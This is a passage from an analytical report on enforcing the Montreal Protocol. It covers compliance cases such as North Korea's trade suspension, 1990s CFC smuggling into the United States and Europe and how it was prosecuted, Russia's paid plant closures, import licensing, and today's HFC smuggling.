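A case usually begins with a country's own yearly report. If the figures exceed a limit, the Secretariat asks for an explanation, and the country may correct an error or submit a plan with yearly targets for getting back within the limits. A country can also report its own breach, and any party can raise a concern about another. The Committee makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides. Its list of measures starts with help, such as money, technology and training (item A), followed by a caution (item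 B). As a last resort, it can suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in controlled chemicals (item C).

Most cases end well before suspension. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes several. Zambia had apparently exceeded its HFC limit, but found that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their separate components. Israel reported itself for exceeding its HCFC limit in 2024, after a wartime order lifted import limits for defence and medical equipment. Weighted by ozone-depleting potential, it used 4.33 tonnes against a limit of 1.60, and its use fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines offered to return to compliance on HFCs by 2035. The parties rejected this as too slow, and the country then submitted a plan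 to comply by 2027. Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline for CFCs, received help and later payments to close its factories.

The parties first suspended a country's rights in November 2025, when they banned trade in HCFCs with North Korea. The Fund had approved $23.6 million to help the country comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to compliance by 2023. It missed its 2021 targets by less than 0.1 per cent, but in 2023, when it had promised to make no HCFCs, it reported making 24.77 weighted tonnes. After the parties had cautioned it three times, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* suspended the trade until North Korea's reports show compliance.

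The suspension affected little trade. No party had reported HCFC exports to North Korea after 2021, and a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea called the measure wholly unacceptable and said it could not comply because UN Security Council sanctions had cut off the equipment and aid it had expected. The UN agencies that had worked there confirmed that sanctions had ended their HCFC projects, though the explanation also suits the government. The parties had imposed their harshest penalty when assistance, their first remedy, was no longer available.

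### Which incentive mattered most

The dates don't show whether trade bans or money did more to bring countries in. The 1987 treaty already contained the trade bans, yet China and India stayed out until the parties had promised money, which suggests that the Fund brought those two in. But the import ban began in January 1990, the list of banned products took shape in 1991, and India joined six months before the export ban. The threat to trade was therefore growing while both governments considered the offer of money.

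The trade bans better explain why small importing countries joined. These countries had few factories to convert and could expect only modest grants, but losing their supply of refrigerants would have been a serious problem. The four countries that sent in compliance data to keep their exemption in 1993 also took the threat seriously, but they were already ratifying the London Amendment, so their behaviour doesn't show that the threat made them join.

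A developing country that joined in 1992 kept its trade, became eligible for grants and had seven years before its first limit. In the example above, the delay and the grants both reduce the cost of 6. If the Fund pays 4 of it, joining is worthwhile once five other countries are in, instead of six. If the Fund paid the full 6, joining would be worthwhile even without a trade ban, but donors would bear the whole cost.

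Substitutes also brought the cost down, which helps explain how countries could meet the deadlines and why $5 billion achieved so much. They are a weaker explanation for why countries joined, because a government could let its industry switch to HFC-134a without joining the treaty, and a country outside it could go on using CFCs while they remained cheaper. But if substitutes had been unavailable or ruinously expensive, probably neither grants on this scale nor a loss of trade would have persuaded China to give up CFCs.

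By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, more than six years before its trade ban takes effect. Money, substitutes and the habit of working through the treaty can evidently bring most countries in without a ban in force. The comparison is imperfect because governments know the ban is coming, and 22 parties have not ratified. The most plausible reading of the whole record is that the Fund was decisive for China and India, the trade bans discouraged smaller countries from holding out, and substitutes kept the cost of both policies low. The relative importance of these factors is uncertain.

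### What trade bans cannot reach

Article 4's ban on trade with non-parties puts pressure on governments that have not accepted the rules. Once every country had joined, no government was left to pressure over CFCs. The ban does not affect a workshop that secretly makes CFC-11 for local foam factories, because the workshop is inside a member country and its product may never cross a border.

If a party to the treaty cannot stop making a chemical for its own market by its deadline, despite taking all practicable steps, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A* requires it to ban exports of used and recycled supplies of that chemical. The ban makes it harder to pass off new material as recycled, but the rule applies only to a party that knows it is still producing.

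Suspension also depends on detecting the violation. The evidence against North Korea consisted of its own reports, and if it had reported zero production in 2023, the Committee would have had much less to act on. The procedure allows the Committee to gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. In July 2026, a Secretariat official told the Committee that, as far as he knew, it had never done so.

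## CFC smuggling into the United States in the 1990s

Private traders committed the first major breaches of the CFC ban. From about 1993, they brought CFC-12 into the United States for use in car air conditioners, without getting the permits or paying the tax that American law required. Factories abroad had usually made the gas legally, and much of it came through ordinary ports with papers that customs officers accepted.

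### Eighty million air conditioners

By 1994 American carmakers had switched to HFC-134a, but about 80 million older cars still used CFC-12, according to the Department of Justice's *Nation-Wide Enforcement Initiative Snares Smugglers of Banned Refrigerant That Destroys Ozone Layer* (1997). Mahoney (1999), in *How much CFC-12 is actually left?*, summarises a report for EPA that put American demand at 27 million pounds in 1998, with 83 per cent of it for vehicles. (A million pounds is about 454 tonnes, and the American tons in this section are short tons of 2,000 pounds.)

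Owners of older cars could still refill their air conditioners from stocks of CFCs made before 1996, which officials in early 1997 expected to last another two years. They could also pay a mechanic to convert the system to HFC-134a, which the Department of Justice said cost $50 to $300. Sheff, in *The Chilling Effect*, a magazine article from about 1997, puts the cost as high as $1,000. He reports that older cars needed new refrigerant every two to three years, and that the price of a refill had risen from about $20 to as much as $200.

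When a refill cost $200, a $300 conversion cost less than two refills, so it saved money for anyone who planned to keep the car for several years. A $1,000 conversion cost as much as five refills, which would cover ten years or more, and few old cars would last that long. Smuggled gas kept the price of refills down. In January 1997, the Associated Press reported that Carol Browner, the head of EPA, had complained that it was delaying the move to substitutes.

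### The profit on one cylinder

The tax that Congress imposed in 1990 rose from $1.37 a pound of CFC-12 that year to $5.35 in 1995, and by 45 cents a year after that. Importers also needed EPA allowances, which shrank each year and ended for new CFC-12 in January 1996. The gas cost as little as $2 a pound abroad and could sell for ten times as much on the American black market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. The Associated Press put the black-market price at $13 to $20 a pound.

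Refrigerant usually came in 30-pound cylinders. In 1995 a full one sold for about $250 on the legal market. With a purchase price of $2 a pound, the sums work out as follows:

| | Lawful importer, 1995 | Smuggler, 1995 | Smuggler, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase abroad | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Excise tax | $160.50 | none | none |
| Sale price | $250 | $250 | $390–600 |
| Left over, before freight and other costs | $29.50 | $190 | $330–540 |

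In 1995 smugglers profited by not paying the tax. By 1997 no one could legally import new CFC-12, and smugglers profited from its scarcity. *Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors* (Chatterjee, 1997) reports a similar price gap, with cylinders selling for less than $35 abroad and $500 in Miami. But the price was volatile. A Canadian study, *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (Shapiro & Associates, 1998), records a brief jump in 1996 from $9.50 a pound to $20. At $9.50 a pound, a smuggler would have made $225 on the same cylinder.

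Garages could make even more. Sheff reports that a garage could buy a smuggled cylinder for $400 and charge customers as much as $80 a pound, for a profit of $2,000.

Low prices were also a sign of smuggling. By about 1994 DuPont had noticed CFCs selling for less than it thought any producer could make them, and it later decided not to use its full production allowance for 1995. In October 1994 an EPA official warned buyers to be suspicious of any CFC-12 that cost less than the tax alone, then $4.35 a pound, according to ACHR News' *Glancing Back CFCs Go to Washington*. The fact sheet *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You* explained that Customs could confiscate smuggled refrigerant from whoever held it, which gave buyers a reason to heed such warnings.

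### How illegal gas passed as legal

Most of the large schemes relied on one of the treaty's exceptions, or on a similar one in American law.

The exception for recycled material was the easiest to abuse. In January 1994 the United States brought its rules into line with the exception and lifted the import quota on used CFCs. Traders then declared new CFC-12 as recycled, and some contaminated it slightly so that laboratory tests would support the label. The EPA responded in 1995 by requiring importers to petition for permission and document where the gas came from.

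Paperwork could determine whether someone was a smuggler or a careless importer. In 1997 prosecutors charged Dennis O'Meara, who ran a refrigerant recycling company near Los Angeles, with trying to smuggle in 28 tons of CFCs. He told the Los Angeles Times that his imports were used gas from Britain and Australia, and that the EPA had failed to answer his petitions within the required 15 days.

Smugglers also passed CFCs off as transit cargo. Developing countries could still buy CFCs, so a trader could lawfully ship them through an American port without paying the tax, as long as the cargo left the country again. Irma Henneberg, who managed shipping companies in south Florida, filed 34 false manifests stating that about 4,000 tons of CFC-12 were going to Curaçao, when the gas actually stayed in the United States. Sheff points out that this would have come to about 55 pounds for each of the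 Caribbean island's 145,000 inhabitants.

A related fraud exploited the rule that exports are subtracted from consumption. An importer with a genuine permit brought in CFCs, sold them in the United States and shipped cylinders of sand abroad. He then reported the sand as exported refrigerant and used the paperwork to import more, according to ACHR News.

One scheme seems to have relied on the exemption for CFCs inside manufactured products. According to an affidavit described in the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Arrested for Smuggling Freon into U.S.* (1999), Richard Schmolke and Edwin Reilly sent six industrial refrigeration units to Venezuela for refurbishment. The units needed three or four pounds of refrigerant to run, but the two men had allegedly built them to hold more than 2,500 pounds, and drained the gas into small cylinders for sale once the units were back in Texas. Reilly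 pleaded guilty to smuggling 75,000 pounds. Schmolke had just been arrested when the department announced the case.

A simpler method was to label CFC-12 as propane or another gas that could be imported legally. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that has investigated the trade since the 1990s, also describes CFCs labelled as their own replacements or hidden behind legal cylinders near the container door. Inspectors could detect this smuggling by testing the contents, but a test could not show whether a cylinder of real CFC-12 was going to Curaçao.

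### From Miami to the Mexican border

In October 1994 EPA, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Customs Service announced a joint investigation. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, an industry group, helped them because smuggled gas took sales from companies that had invested in substitutes.

In the first criminal case, a Miami grand jury indicted two people on 18 January 1995 for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1995, misdated 1994) called it the first known use of the Clean Air Act against CFC smugglers. The case became part of Operation Cool Breeze, a Miami task force of Customs, EPA and IRS agents working with federal prosecutors. Henneberg was convicted that August and sentenced to 57 months in prison.

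The next defendants were two Miami traders, Bruce Burrell and Casey Raja. Burrell had fled to Costa Rica, which arrested and extradited him. He admitted conspiring to smuggle 285 tons of CFCs, according to Zagaris's *Miami Person Pleads Guilty in Smuggling CFCs after Arrest In and Extradition* (1996). Raja received a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. EPA reported that defendants in the case had tried to persuade witnesses to lie and to destroy subpoenaed documents.

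The largest tax case followed in September 1996, when prosecutors accused Refrigeration U.S.A., a Miami company, and three individuals of importing more than 4,000 tons of CFCs and evading over $22 million in excise tax. According to the Department of Justice's *Miami Federal Grand Jury Indicts Four in Multi-Million Dollar "Freon" Excise Tax* (1996), the defendants had sent EPA false shipping documents showing that the gas had left the country.

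By January 1999 Cool Breeze had seized more than a million pounds of CFCs and produced 17 convictions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*. It had also recovered $5.4 million from overseas accounts. But much of the traffic had moved from Miami to the Mexican border. The head of Customs described this "dramatic shift" in January 1997 and said it was similar to the one his agency had seen with drugs.

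Smugglers at the border often carried small loads and made no false customs declaration. A taco stand in Tijuana sold one-pound cans of CFCs that customers could carry across in a pocket. One man tried to take 60 pounds from Mexico to Houston on a Greyhound bus, according to EPA's *Texas Man Sentenced for Smuggling CFCs* (1997). A smuggler in Matamoros told Sheff that he earned $30,000 from six night runs by boat and truck.

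Inspectors could not search every truck for CFCs, and drug-sniffing dogs were no help. Sharon Reils, a Customs agent in Brownsville, Texas, relied on informants, shipping documents and records of who was buying and selling. Many of the larger seizures began when one smuggler informed on another.

On 9 January 1997 the Department of Justice announced CFC smuggling charges in five federal districts, from San Diego to Savannah, as part of a national campaign that had begun quietly in November 1995. One Texas indictment involved just over 1,000 pounds of CFCs. In Georgia, prosecutors accused a man of conspiring to bring 150,000 pounds across the Mexican border.

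By June 1999 the campaign had led to 88 convictions, a total of 48 years in prison, and $68 million in fines and restitution. Prison time averaged six and a half months per defendant, and many received less. The man on the Greyhound bus could avoid prison by completing a year's probation. Larry LeBlanc, who helped smuggle 75 tons from Canada, was fined $7,000, or less than five cents a pound. He received 15 months in prison only because the judge went beyond sentencing guidelines that allowed probation.

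The Environmental Investigation Agency reports 119 convictions and guilty pleas, 76 years of imprisonment, $70 million in fines and restitution, and 900 tonnes of seized CFCs for 1998 to mid-2003. The $70 million is so close to the $68 million reported in 1999 that the agency's figures are probably running totals from the start of the campaign. If so, the courts imposed few large financial penalties after 1999.

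### How much came in

Between 1994 and Attorney General Janet Reno's announcement of the 1997 charges, the government confiscated 1.5 million pounds of CFCs. Officials estimated that smugglers had brought in at least 20 million pounds in 1996 alone, so three years of seizures amounted to at most 7.5 per cent of one year's estimated traffic.

Other estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Period | Million pounds | Method |
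|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and government, 1995 | one year | 40 | none given |
| Federal officials, January 1997 | 1996 | at least 20 | none given |
| Sheff | about three years | 60 | none given |
| EPA's consultants | 1994 and 1995 | 15–30 | study of supply and demand |
| EPA's consultants | 1996 and 1997 | 5–10 | study of supply and demand |

The Environmental Investigation Agency's figure of 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes for 1994 and 1995 is almost certainly the consultants' range converted into short tons rather than an independent estimate. Sheff's 60 million pounds matches the officials' 20 million a year, so it may not be independent either. He values the gas at $1.5 billion, or $25 a pound, which is more than the highest black-market price the Associated Press reported.

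The consultants, ICF, had a computer model that estimated how much CFC-12 the country's air conditioners and refrigerators needed each year to replace leaks. They compared this demand with the stocks in warehouses and the amount recovered from old equipment. In principle, smuggling can be estimated from what is left over:

$$\text{smuggled} = \text{demand} + \text{growth in stocks} - \text{legal new supply} - \text{recovered gas}$$

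The calculation depends on the figures for stocks, which were poor. Shapiro & Associates reproduce the model's estimates of American stocks, which total between 31 million and 69 million pounds. The difference of 38 million pounds is larger than every yearly estimate of smuggling except the one of 40 million. In the version of the model they describe, illegal imports were acknowledged but left out of the calculation. The later report included them, but the Department of Justice's summary gives only the resulting ranges and doesn't explain how the consultants reached them.

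Court cases give a minimum for the amount smuggled. Henneberg's case involved 4,000 tons (8 million pounds) between December 1993 and March 1995, more than half of the consultants' lower figure for 1994 and 1995. The Refrigeration U.S.A. indictment involved a similar quantity, but some of it may have been the same gas, since both cases relied on false proof of re-export from Miami. Even counting Henneberg alone, a total near 15 million pounds would mean that everyone else smuggled relatively little, so the true figure was probably well above that.

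The official estimates for 1996 cannot both be right. The consultants put two years of smuggling at 10 million pounds or less, while officials put a single year at 20 million or more. Both figures also suited the government, which used the higher one to help launch a crackdown and the lower one, two years later, to help show that the crackdown had worked. The consultants' estimate deserves more weight because it at least rests on a study of the market. The price also doubled briefly in 1996, which fits a shortage better than a market supplied with 20 million smuggled pounds.

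By either estimate, the authorities seized very little of what was smuggled. If smugglers brought in 15 million to 30 million pounds in 1994 and 1995, and half of the consultants' later range in 1996, the authorities confiscated between 4 and 9 per cent of the total. Using the officials' figure for 1996 instead, they confiscated 3 to 4 per cent.

### "Second only to cocaine"

Accounts of the Montreal Protocol often say that CFCs were the most valuable contraband in Miami after cocaine. The earliest version found for this report dates from October 1994, when George White, a Customs agent in Miami, said that the amount of CFC smuggling through the city was second only to drugs.

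Thomas Watts-FitzGerald, the federal prosecutor who led many of the Miami cases, later gave Sheff a narrower version. He said the dollar value of *intercepted* CFCs was second only to that of intercepted drugs. This ranking covers only seizures and doesn't measure the total amount smuggled in.

In its 2023 briefing, the Environmental Investigation Agency attributes the cocaine version to "one Florida State Attorney" and cites its own 1997 report. The unnamed official may have been Watts-FitzGerald, although he worked for the federal government, not Florida. Elsewhere the organization states without attribution that CFCs ranked second only to cocaine by 1995. The earlier remark compared CFCs with drugs in general and covered only seizures, while the cocaine version covers everything entering the port.

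The ranking may well have been true of seizures, but it doesn't show how far second place was behind first. Reno valued all the CFCs confiscated nationwide since 1994 at up to $18 million, or about $6 million a year.

Utne's *Black Market for Freon Still Booming* (2007), which summarises a 1998 magazine article, says that the profit margin on CFCs was twice that on cocaine, "ounce for ounce". At $20 a pound, an ounce of CFC-12 sold for $1.25, so the claim can only make sense if it means profit as a percentage of the purchase price.

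### Why the trade faded

The consultants' estimate of smuggling fell by two-thirds between 1994–95 and 1996–97, and they credited law enforcement. Old cars could not have been scrapped fast enough to explain the drop. If a tenth of the cars using CFC-12 were scrapped each year, demand would be only 19 per cent lower after two years.

Prices help to distinguish between the two explanations. Scrapping reduces demand, which should lower the price of CFC-12, while arrests and seizures reduce supply, which should raise it. The price rose in 1996, and ACHR News' *Buying, selling black market CFCs* later reported black-market prices of up to $30 a pound, so supply had evidently tightened.

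The fall in smuggling probably owed as much to the 1996 ban on new CFC-12 and EPA's checks on imports as to the prison sentences, though no study has measured their effects separately. The ban would have raised the price even without prosecutions. It also ended allowances for new CFC-12, so traders could no longer hide extra shipments behind a genuine quota, and EPA was now checking claims that imports were recycled.

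Over a longer period, demand mattered more. At the same illustrative scrapping rate, only about a third of the cars would remain after ten years. Conversion also became cheaper, and WardsAuto reported that some conversions cost only $100 to $200 more than the repair the car already needed. In May 2000 a manager at a refrigerant company said that demand for CFCs was falling along with supply and that those who still needed them would find enough (Powell, 2000, *Are there enough refrigerant supplies to go around?*).

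Some smuggling continued. That same month, a police patrol in Fort Lauderdale stopped a boat for running without lights and found about ninety cylinders in false compartments (EPA, *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling*, 2000). The cargo weighed about 2,700 pounds, compared with Henneberg's 8 million.

Enforcement and tighter import rules best explain the early decline in smuggling, and the loss of customers explains why the trade did not recover. None of these reduced production abroad. Jim Vallette, who studied the CFC trade for environmental groups, argued in 1997 that smugglers would adapt to any enforcement as long as foreign factories kept supplying them. By 1999 some smugglers were turning from the United States to markets in developing countries.

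## Closing the factories and licensing the trade

Arrests at the American border did not stop foreign factories from making CFCs. Donors then paid Russia and China to close their plants, and in 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that every country must license its CFC imports and exports.

### Russia misses the deadline

The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1988 as a developed country, and Russia took over its obligations. Russia had to stop making CFCs by January 1996, but in May 1995, with its economy in crisis, it warned the other parties that it would miss the deadline. As a developed country, it was supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund and could not draw on it. It was more than $54 million behind on its payments, according to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996).

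The case went to the Implementation Committee, which included Russia. The Ozone Secretariat lists Russia among the nine members present in August 1995, when the Committee found that Russia had failed to report required data. In December, over Russia's objections, the full meeting of the parties restricted its exports and recommended financial help. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* let Russia keep supplying Belarus, Ukraine and other developed-country parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States if it prevented them from re-exporting the gas. Russia also had to report its progress each year, and if its reports raised questions, donors were to withhold money until the Committee had settled them. A year later, UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* recorded that Russia was in breach.

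The export rules left a gap for cargo in transit. According to a 1999 World Bank prospectus, Russia exported 3,954 tonnes in 1997. About 45 per cent went to rich countries as transit cargo, with papers from the importing countries promising that it would go on to developing ones. Smugglers in Miami had already relied on the same promise. The Environmental Investigation Agency found that most of the CFCs smuggled into the United States in the mid-1990s came from Russia through brokers in Europe.

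Estimates of how much the seven Russian plants could make differ widely. *It comes and it goes*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, cites a UNEP figure of 52,700 tonnes for 1996. The World Bank's plant-by-plant figures add up to about 139,000 tonnes, including a small amount of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The Bank's list is more detailed, but the Russian government proposed to divide the closure money partly by capacity, so each company had a reason to overstate its own. By 1997, actual output was far below both estimates. It had fallen from 117,930 tonnes in 1990 to about 15,900, largely because Russian industry was shrinking.

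### Seven plants and one payment

Russia introduced production quotas in 1996 but let companies exceed them. Chimprom, in Volgograd, had special permission to exceed its 1997 quota of 5,000 tonnes, and made 7,023 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that year. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), producers would probably keep selling cheap CFCs unless someone paid them to stop, and Russian manufacturers would put off switching to substitutes as long as those sales continued.

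In October 1998, ten countries meeting in Moscow confirmed pledges of about $19 million. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that supports environmental projects in poorer and formerly communist countries, was to bring the total to $27 million. Of this, $24.7 million was compensation for the seven companies, and the rest paid for supervision, inspections and technical help.

No company received any money until all seven had signed. Each then got 30 per cent of its share, and the other 70 per cent depended on proof that all seven had permanently eliminated their production capacity. If the shares had been equal, each company would have received about $1.1 million at the start and $2.5 million at the end. If one company had then kept its plant running, the other six would have lost almost $15 million between them.

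The Russian government also had to ban production by decree, which it did in May 1999, with exceptions for feedstock and essential uses. It agreed to repay the grant if anyone in Russia resumed production, even at a plant outside the programme.

Each company wrote a closure plan listing the equipment it would dismantle, disconnect or use for something else. Inspectors were then to compare the company's records of raw materials, production and shipments, interview its employees, and sample its storage tanks. They were also to check tank cars for carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, because a company that falsified its production figures would still need deliveries of these raw materials to make CFCs. The programme allowed unannounced visits, and the World Bank agreed to monitor the sites for five years.

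Production stopped at the end of 2000, and the plants had closed permanently by mid-2001. The Bank then released the last $17.3 million, as edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reported. Before production stopped, the companies had doubled their output, from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. Russia had planned to build up stocks for old equipment, which may explain part of the increase.

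The last-minute production also makes the programme look cheaper than it was. The Bank calculates a cost of $0.90 per kilogram of annual production ended, based on output in 2000. Based on 1998 output, the cost would be about $1.85. That is still less than the $2 a kilogram that Chinese traders charged for CFC-12 in 1997, and donors paid it only once.

### China, India and the plants nobody listed

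Smugglers had already found a supplier in China before the Russian plants closed. China's CFC production rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The treaty allowed this because developing countries faced no limit until 1999. Under a later agreement, the Multilateral Fund paid China to close its CFC factories by 2007 instead of 2010. India, which made CFCs mostly for its own market, also closed its plants with the Fund's support.

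The traders stayed in business for a time after the closures. In 2005 the Environmental Investigation Agency sent undercover investigators back to a company in Ningbo that had twice offered them illegal CFCs. The company had changed its name. Its sales manager said it had used up its export licence, but offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a.

Paying factories to close works only if the funder knows which factories exist. In Russia, the inspectors had a list of seven sites and a plan for each. The promise to repay covered production anywhere in the country, but nobody was assigned to look for plants that weren't on the list. Inspectors might have found one by tracing carbon tetrachloride from its makers to all its buyers, but the programme checked for the chemical only at the seven sites.

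The treaty's own procedure has the same weakness. The parties have never defined secret production as a compliance issue, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) points out. Illegal CFC-11 plants in China later operated for years undetected by the treaty's monitoring.

### Smuggling into Europe

The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995, a year before the United States, but took longer to act against smugglers. Molly O'Meara reports in *Europe's illegal trade in ozone-altering substances* that an EU group set up to study the trade disbanded in 1996 for lack of evidence. There were signs of smuggling, however. The researcher Duncan Brack pointed out that year that the price of CFC-12 had risen twelvefold in the United States since the phase-out there, but only three- or fourfold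 in Europe.

Dehon, a European company with about a third of the region's CFC business, tried to measure the trade. It used the same kind of subtraction as EPA's consultants, with its own sales as a guide to the size of the market. Down To Earth published the results, in tonnes:

| | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 14,000 | 9,500 |
| Legal supply from stocks | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Legal supply from recycling | 1,000 | 1,000 |
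| Remainder, presumed smuggled | 8,000 | 6,500 |

The smuggling estimate depends heavily on Dehon's market share. If the company had 40 per cent of the market in 1995 instead of a third, total sales were about 11,700 tonnes and smuggling about 5,700. Other industry analysts put the black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. All these estimates indicate a large trade, but they differ widely on its size.

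As in the United States, smugglers in Europe relied on false labels and the exception for recycled gas. In 1995 Dutch inspectors found several dozen tonnes of new CFCs labelled "Regenerated". The Netherlands banned all CFC imports because its officials could not reliably tell new gas from recycled. But that same year the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, where factories were still making new CFCs and companies had no incentive to recover old ones.

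The first big case came in 1997. Taifun, a German company, had been buying CFC-12 and halons from China with shipping papers that described them as R-227, a legal substitute that nobody in China made at the time. Taifun told customers the gas was recycled from German military stocks. A Belgian buyer became suspicious when cylinders arrived with Chinese markings, and tests showed the contents were too pure to be recycled. The buyer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes in Rotterdam.

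Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons over three years. It could buy CFC-12 for $2 a kilogram and sell it for $35, so it could have made a gross profit of more than $21 million on the CFCs alone. In 2001 its director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, about 1 per cent of that amount.

Other suppliers knew how to avoid Taifun's mistake. A trader in Ningbo told undercover investigators in 1997 that "some clients ask us to reduce purity and make R12 like recycled". The EU later banned the sale and use of CFCs, with a few exceptions, so for most uses sellers could no longer pass off smuggled gas as legal by calling it recycled.

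### How licensing works

In September 1997, the parties added Article 4B to the treaty. It required each party to set up a system by January 2000 for licensing imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed controlled substances. Customs officers could then seize a shipment because it had no licence, without having to prove where the gas came from or where it was going.

In a well-run licensing system, an importer applies to a national office for permission to bring in a stated amount of a named chemical. If the importer has enough quota left, the office issues a licence for that shipment. Customs officers check the cargo against the licence and record what arrived. The exporting country also licenses, checks and records the shipment, and the two licensing offices can consult each other before the ship sails.

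A separate licence for each shipment makes fraud harder. Suppose an importer has an annual licence for 100 tonnes and brings 100 tonnes into each of three ports. Customs officers at each port see a valid licence, and nobody notices the extra 200 tonnes unless someone adds up the records. If the licence names one shipment and customs cancels it on arrival, the importer cannot use it again.

Since 2006, officials have been able to check licences with each other through a voluntary system called informal Prior Informed Consent, or iPIC. In submissions for a 2019 enforcement award, officials reported checks that stopped more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade between 11 countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. That is more than twice the 900 tonnes of CFCs that the American campaign seized.

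### Looking for missing cargo

Countries can also compare their records after the trade. If one country reports exporting 500 tonnes of CFC-12 to another, and the second reports importing only 320 tonnes from the first, 180 tonnes are unaccounted for. Some of the gas may have left in December and arrived in January, or gone legally to a third country. If neither explains the difference, smugglers may have diverted the cargo on the way or brought it in without declaring it.

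A single country's records can also reveal a problem. Austria's trade statistics showed CFC imports rising from 744 tonnes in 1993 to 1,518 in 1994, but importers had not registered most of the gas with the environment ministry. Imports were still unlicensed, and traders were apparently stockpiling CFCs to sell elsewhere in the EU once Austria joined in 1995.

A case in Nepal shows how much such comparisons can miss. Between early 1999 and mid-2000, Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes of CFCs, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Traders were smuggling the gas into India, often on handcarts. India's import tax was 54 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in Nepal. Much of the gas came from European factories that were still allowed to supply developing countries. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites an estimate that 880 tonnes entered India this way. Even if all of Nepal's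 declared imports had gone to India, they would account for less than half of that.

Comparisons between countries' trade records fail most often because one country's data is missing. Each year since 2019, between 79 and 87 parties have failed to report where their imports came from, according to the agency's 2025 briefing. Their imports made up 18 to 38 per cent of the total by weight. Cargo that passes through a free-trade zone may also appear under the wrong country of origin or destination.

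Comparing the exporting and importing countries' records cannot reveal false labels. If a trader ships CFC-12 as HFC-134a, both countries record the same amount of HFC-134a, and their figures match. To catch such fraud, UNEP's training programmes supply customs officers with handheld gas identifiers.

Experts commissioned by the parties reviewed 20 licensing systems in 2006 and found that the systems differed widely, with little evidence of how well they worked. They recommended better cross-checking and a central office to compare records for each shipment. The parties supported much of this in principle but turned to other matters, and most of the recommendations were never carried out.

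### HFC smuggling today

Controlling HFCs is a test of whether governments have learned from the CFC trade. The EU has been cutting its supply of HFCs since 2015. When the cuts reached 37 per cent in 2018, prices peaked at six to thirteen times their 2015 level, and smuggling surged. Smugglers used vans, refrigerated trucks and passenger coaches, and some told investigators that they regularly bribed border officials.

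European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020. Estimates of the total illegal trade are less reliable. In 2022 the European industry put it at up to 30 per cent of the market, costing companies as much as €640 million a year in lost profits, but producers gain from stricter enforcement and so have an interest in a high estimate. A 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hesse found that about 25 per cent of the HFC-134a used there was illegal. This figure is also uncertain, because 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether a quota covered their gas. But the two estimates are similar and came from organisations with different interests.

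Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In 2022 a Spanish and European police operation led to 27 arrests and the seizure of 111 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting substances, worth €11 million. In one instance, gas declared as in transit through Valencia to Jordan ended up on the Spanish market. In March 2025 Romanian authorities acted against two companies over untaxed sales that caused about €2 million in damages.

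Penalties can still be small compared with the profits. In 2020 a representative of an HFC producer estimated that a single shipment smuggled into the EU could earn €200,000, while the fine could be as low as €5,000. If smugglers lost nothing but the fine, customs would have to catch about 98 of every 100 shipments to make the trade unprofitable. Losing the gas raises the cost considerably, so seizures probably deter smugglers more than such fines do.

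The United States set up a task force on illegal HFC imports in 2021, before its own cuts had gone far. In its first year, the task force blocked illegal imports equivalent to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If all of this had been R-404A, a commercial refrigerant with a strong warming effect, it would have weighed about 230 tonnes. The EPA also cancelled import allowances worth more than five million tonnes of carbon dioxide over suspected violations. In September 2024, a San Diego man became the first person convicted under the American HFC law, for smuggling refrigerants across the border in vehicles and offering them for sale online. These figures cover only what the authorities caught, so they can't be used to estimate how much got through.

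The 2025 briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency uses a review by the treaty's Secretariat to show how far licensing falls short. The Secretariat examined 100 systems and counted how many mentioned each feature:

| Feature | Systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | 79 |
| Licences for exports | 70 |
| A separate licence for each shipment | 29 |
| Fully electronic and linked to customs | 25 |
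| Control of transit cargo | about 25 |

A country may license exports without mentioning it in its summary, so the real numbers could be higher. But a country only has to report that it has a licensing system, and nobody checks whether the system meets the treaty's requirements, except that the Multilateral Fund sometimes reviews licensing in countries it supports. Among those that use small amounts, it selects only a fifth for review.

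Countries also report few of the smuggling cases they find. Between 2002 and early 2023, they reported 559 cases to the Secretariat, involving about 1,781 tonnes. Using public reports, the agency counted 638 seizures totalling 5,866 tonnes over roughly the same period. The number of cases is similar, but the weight is more than three times as high, so the official record seems to be missing some of the largest seizures.

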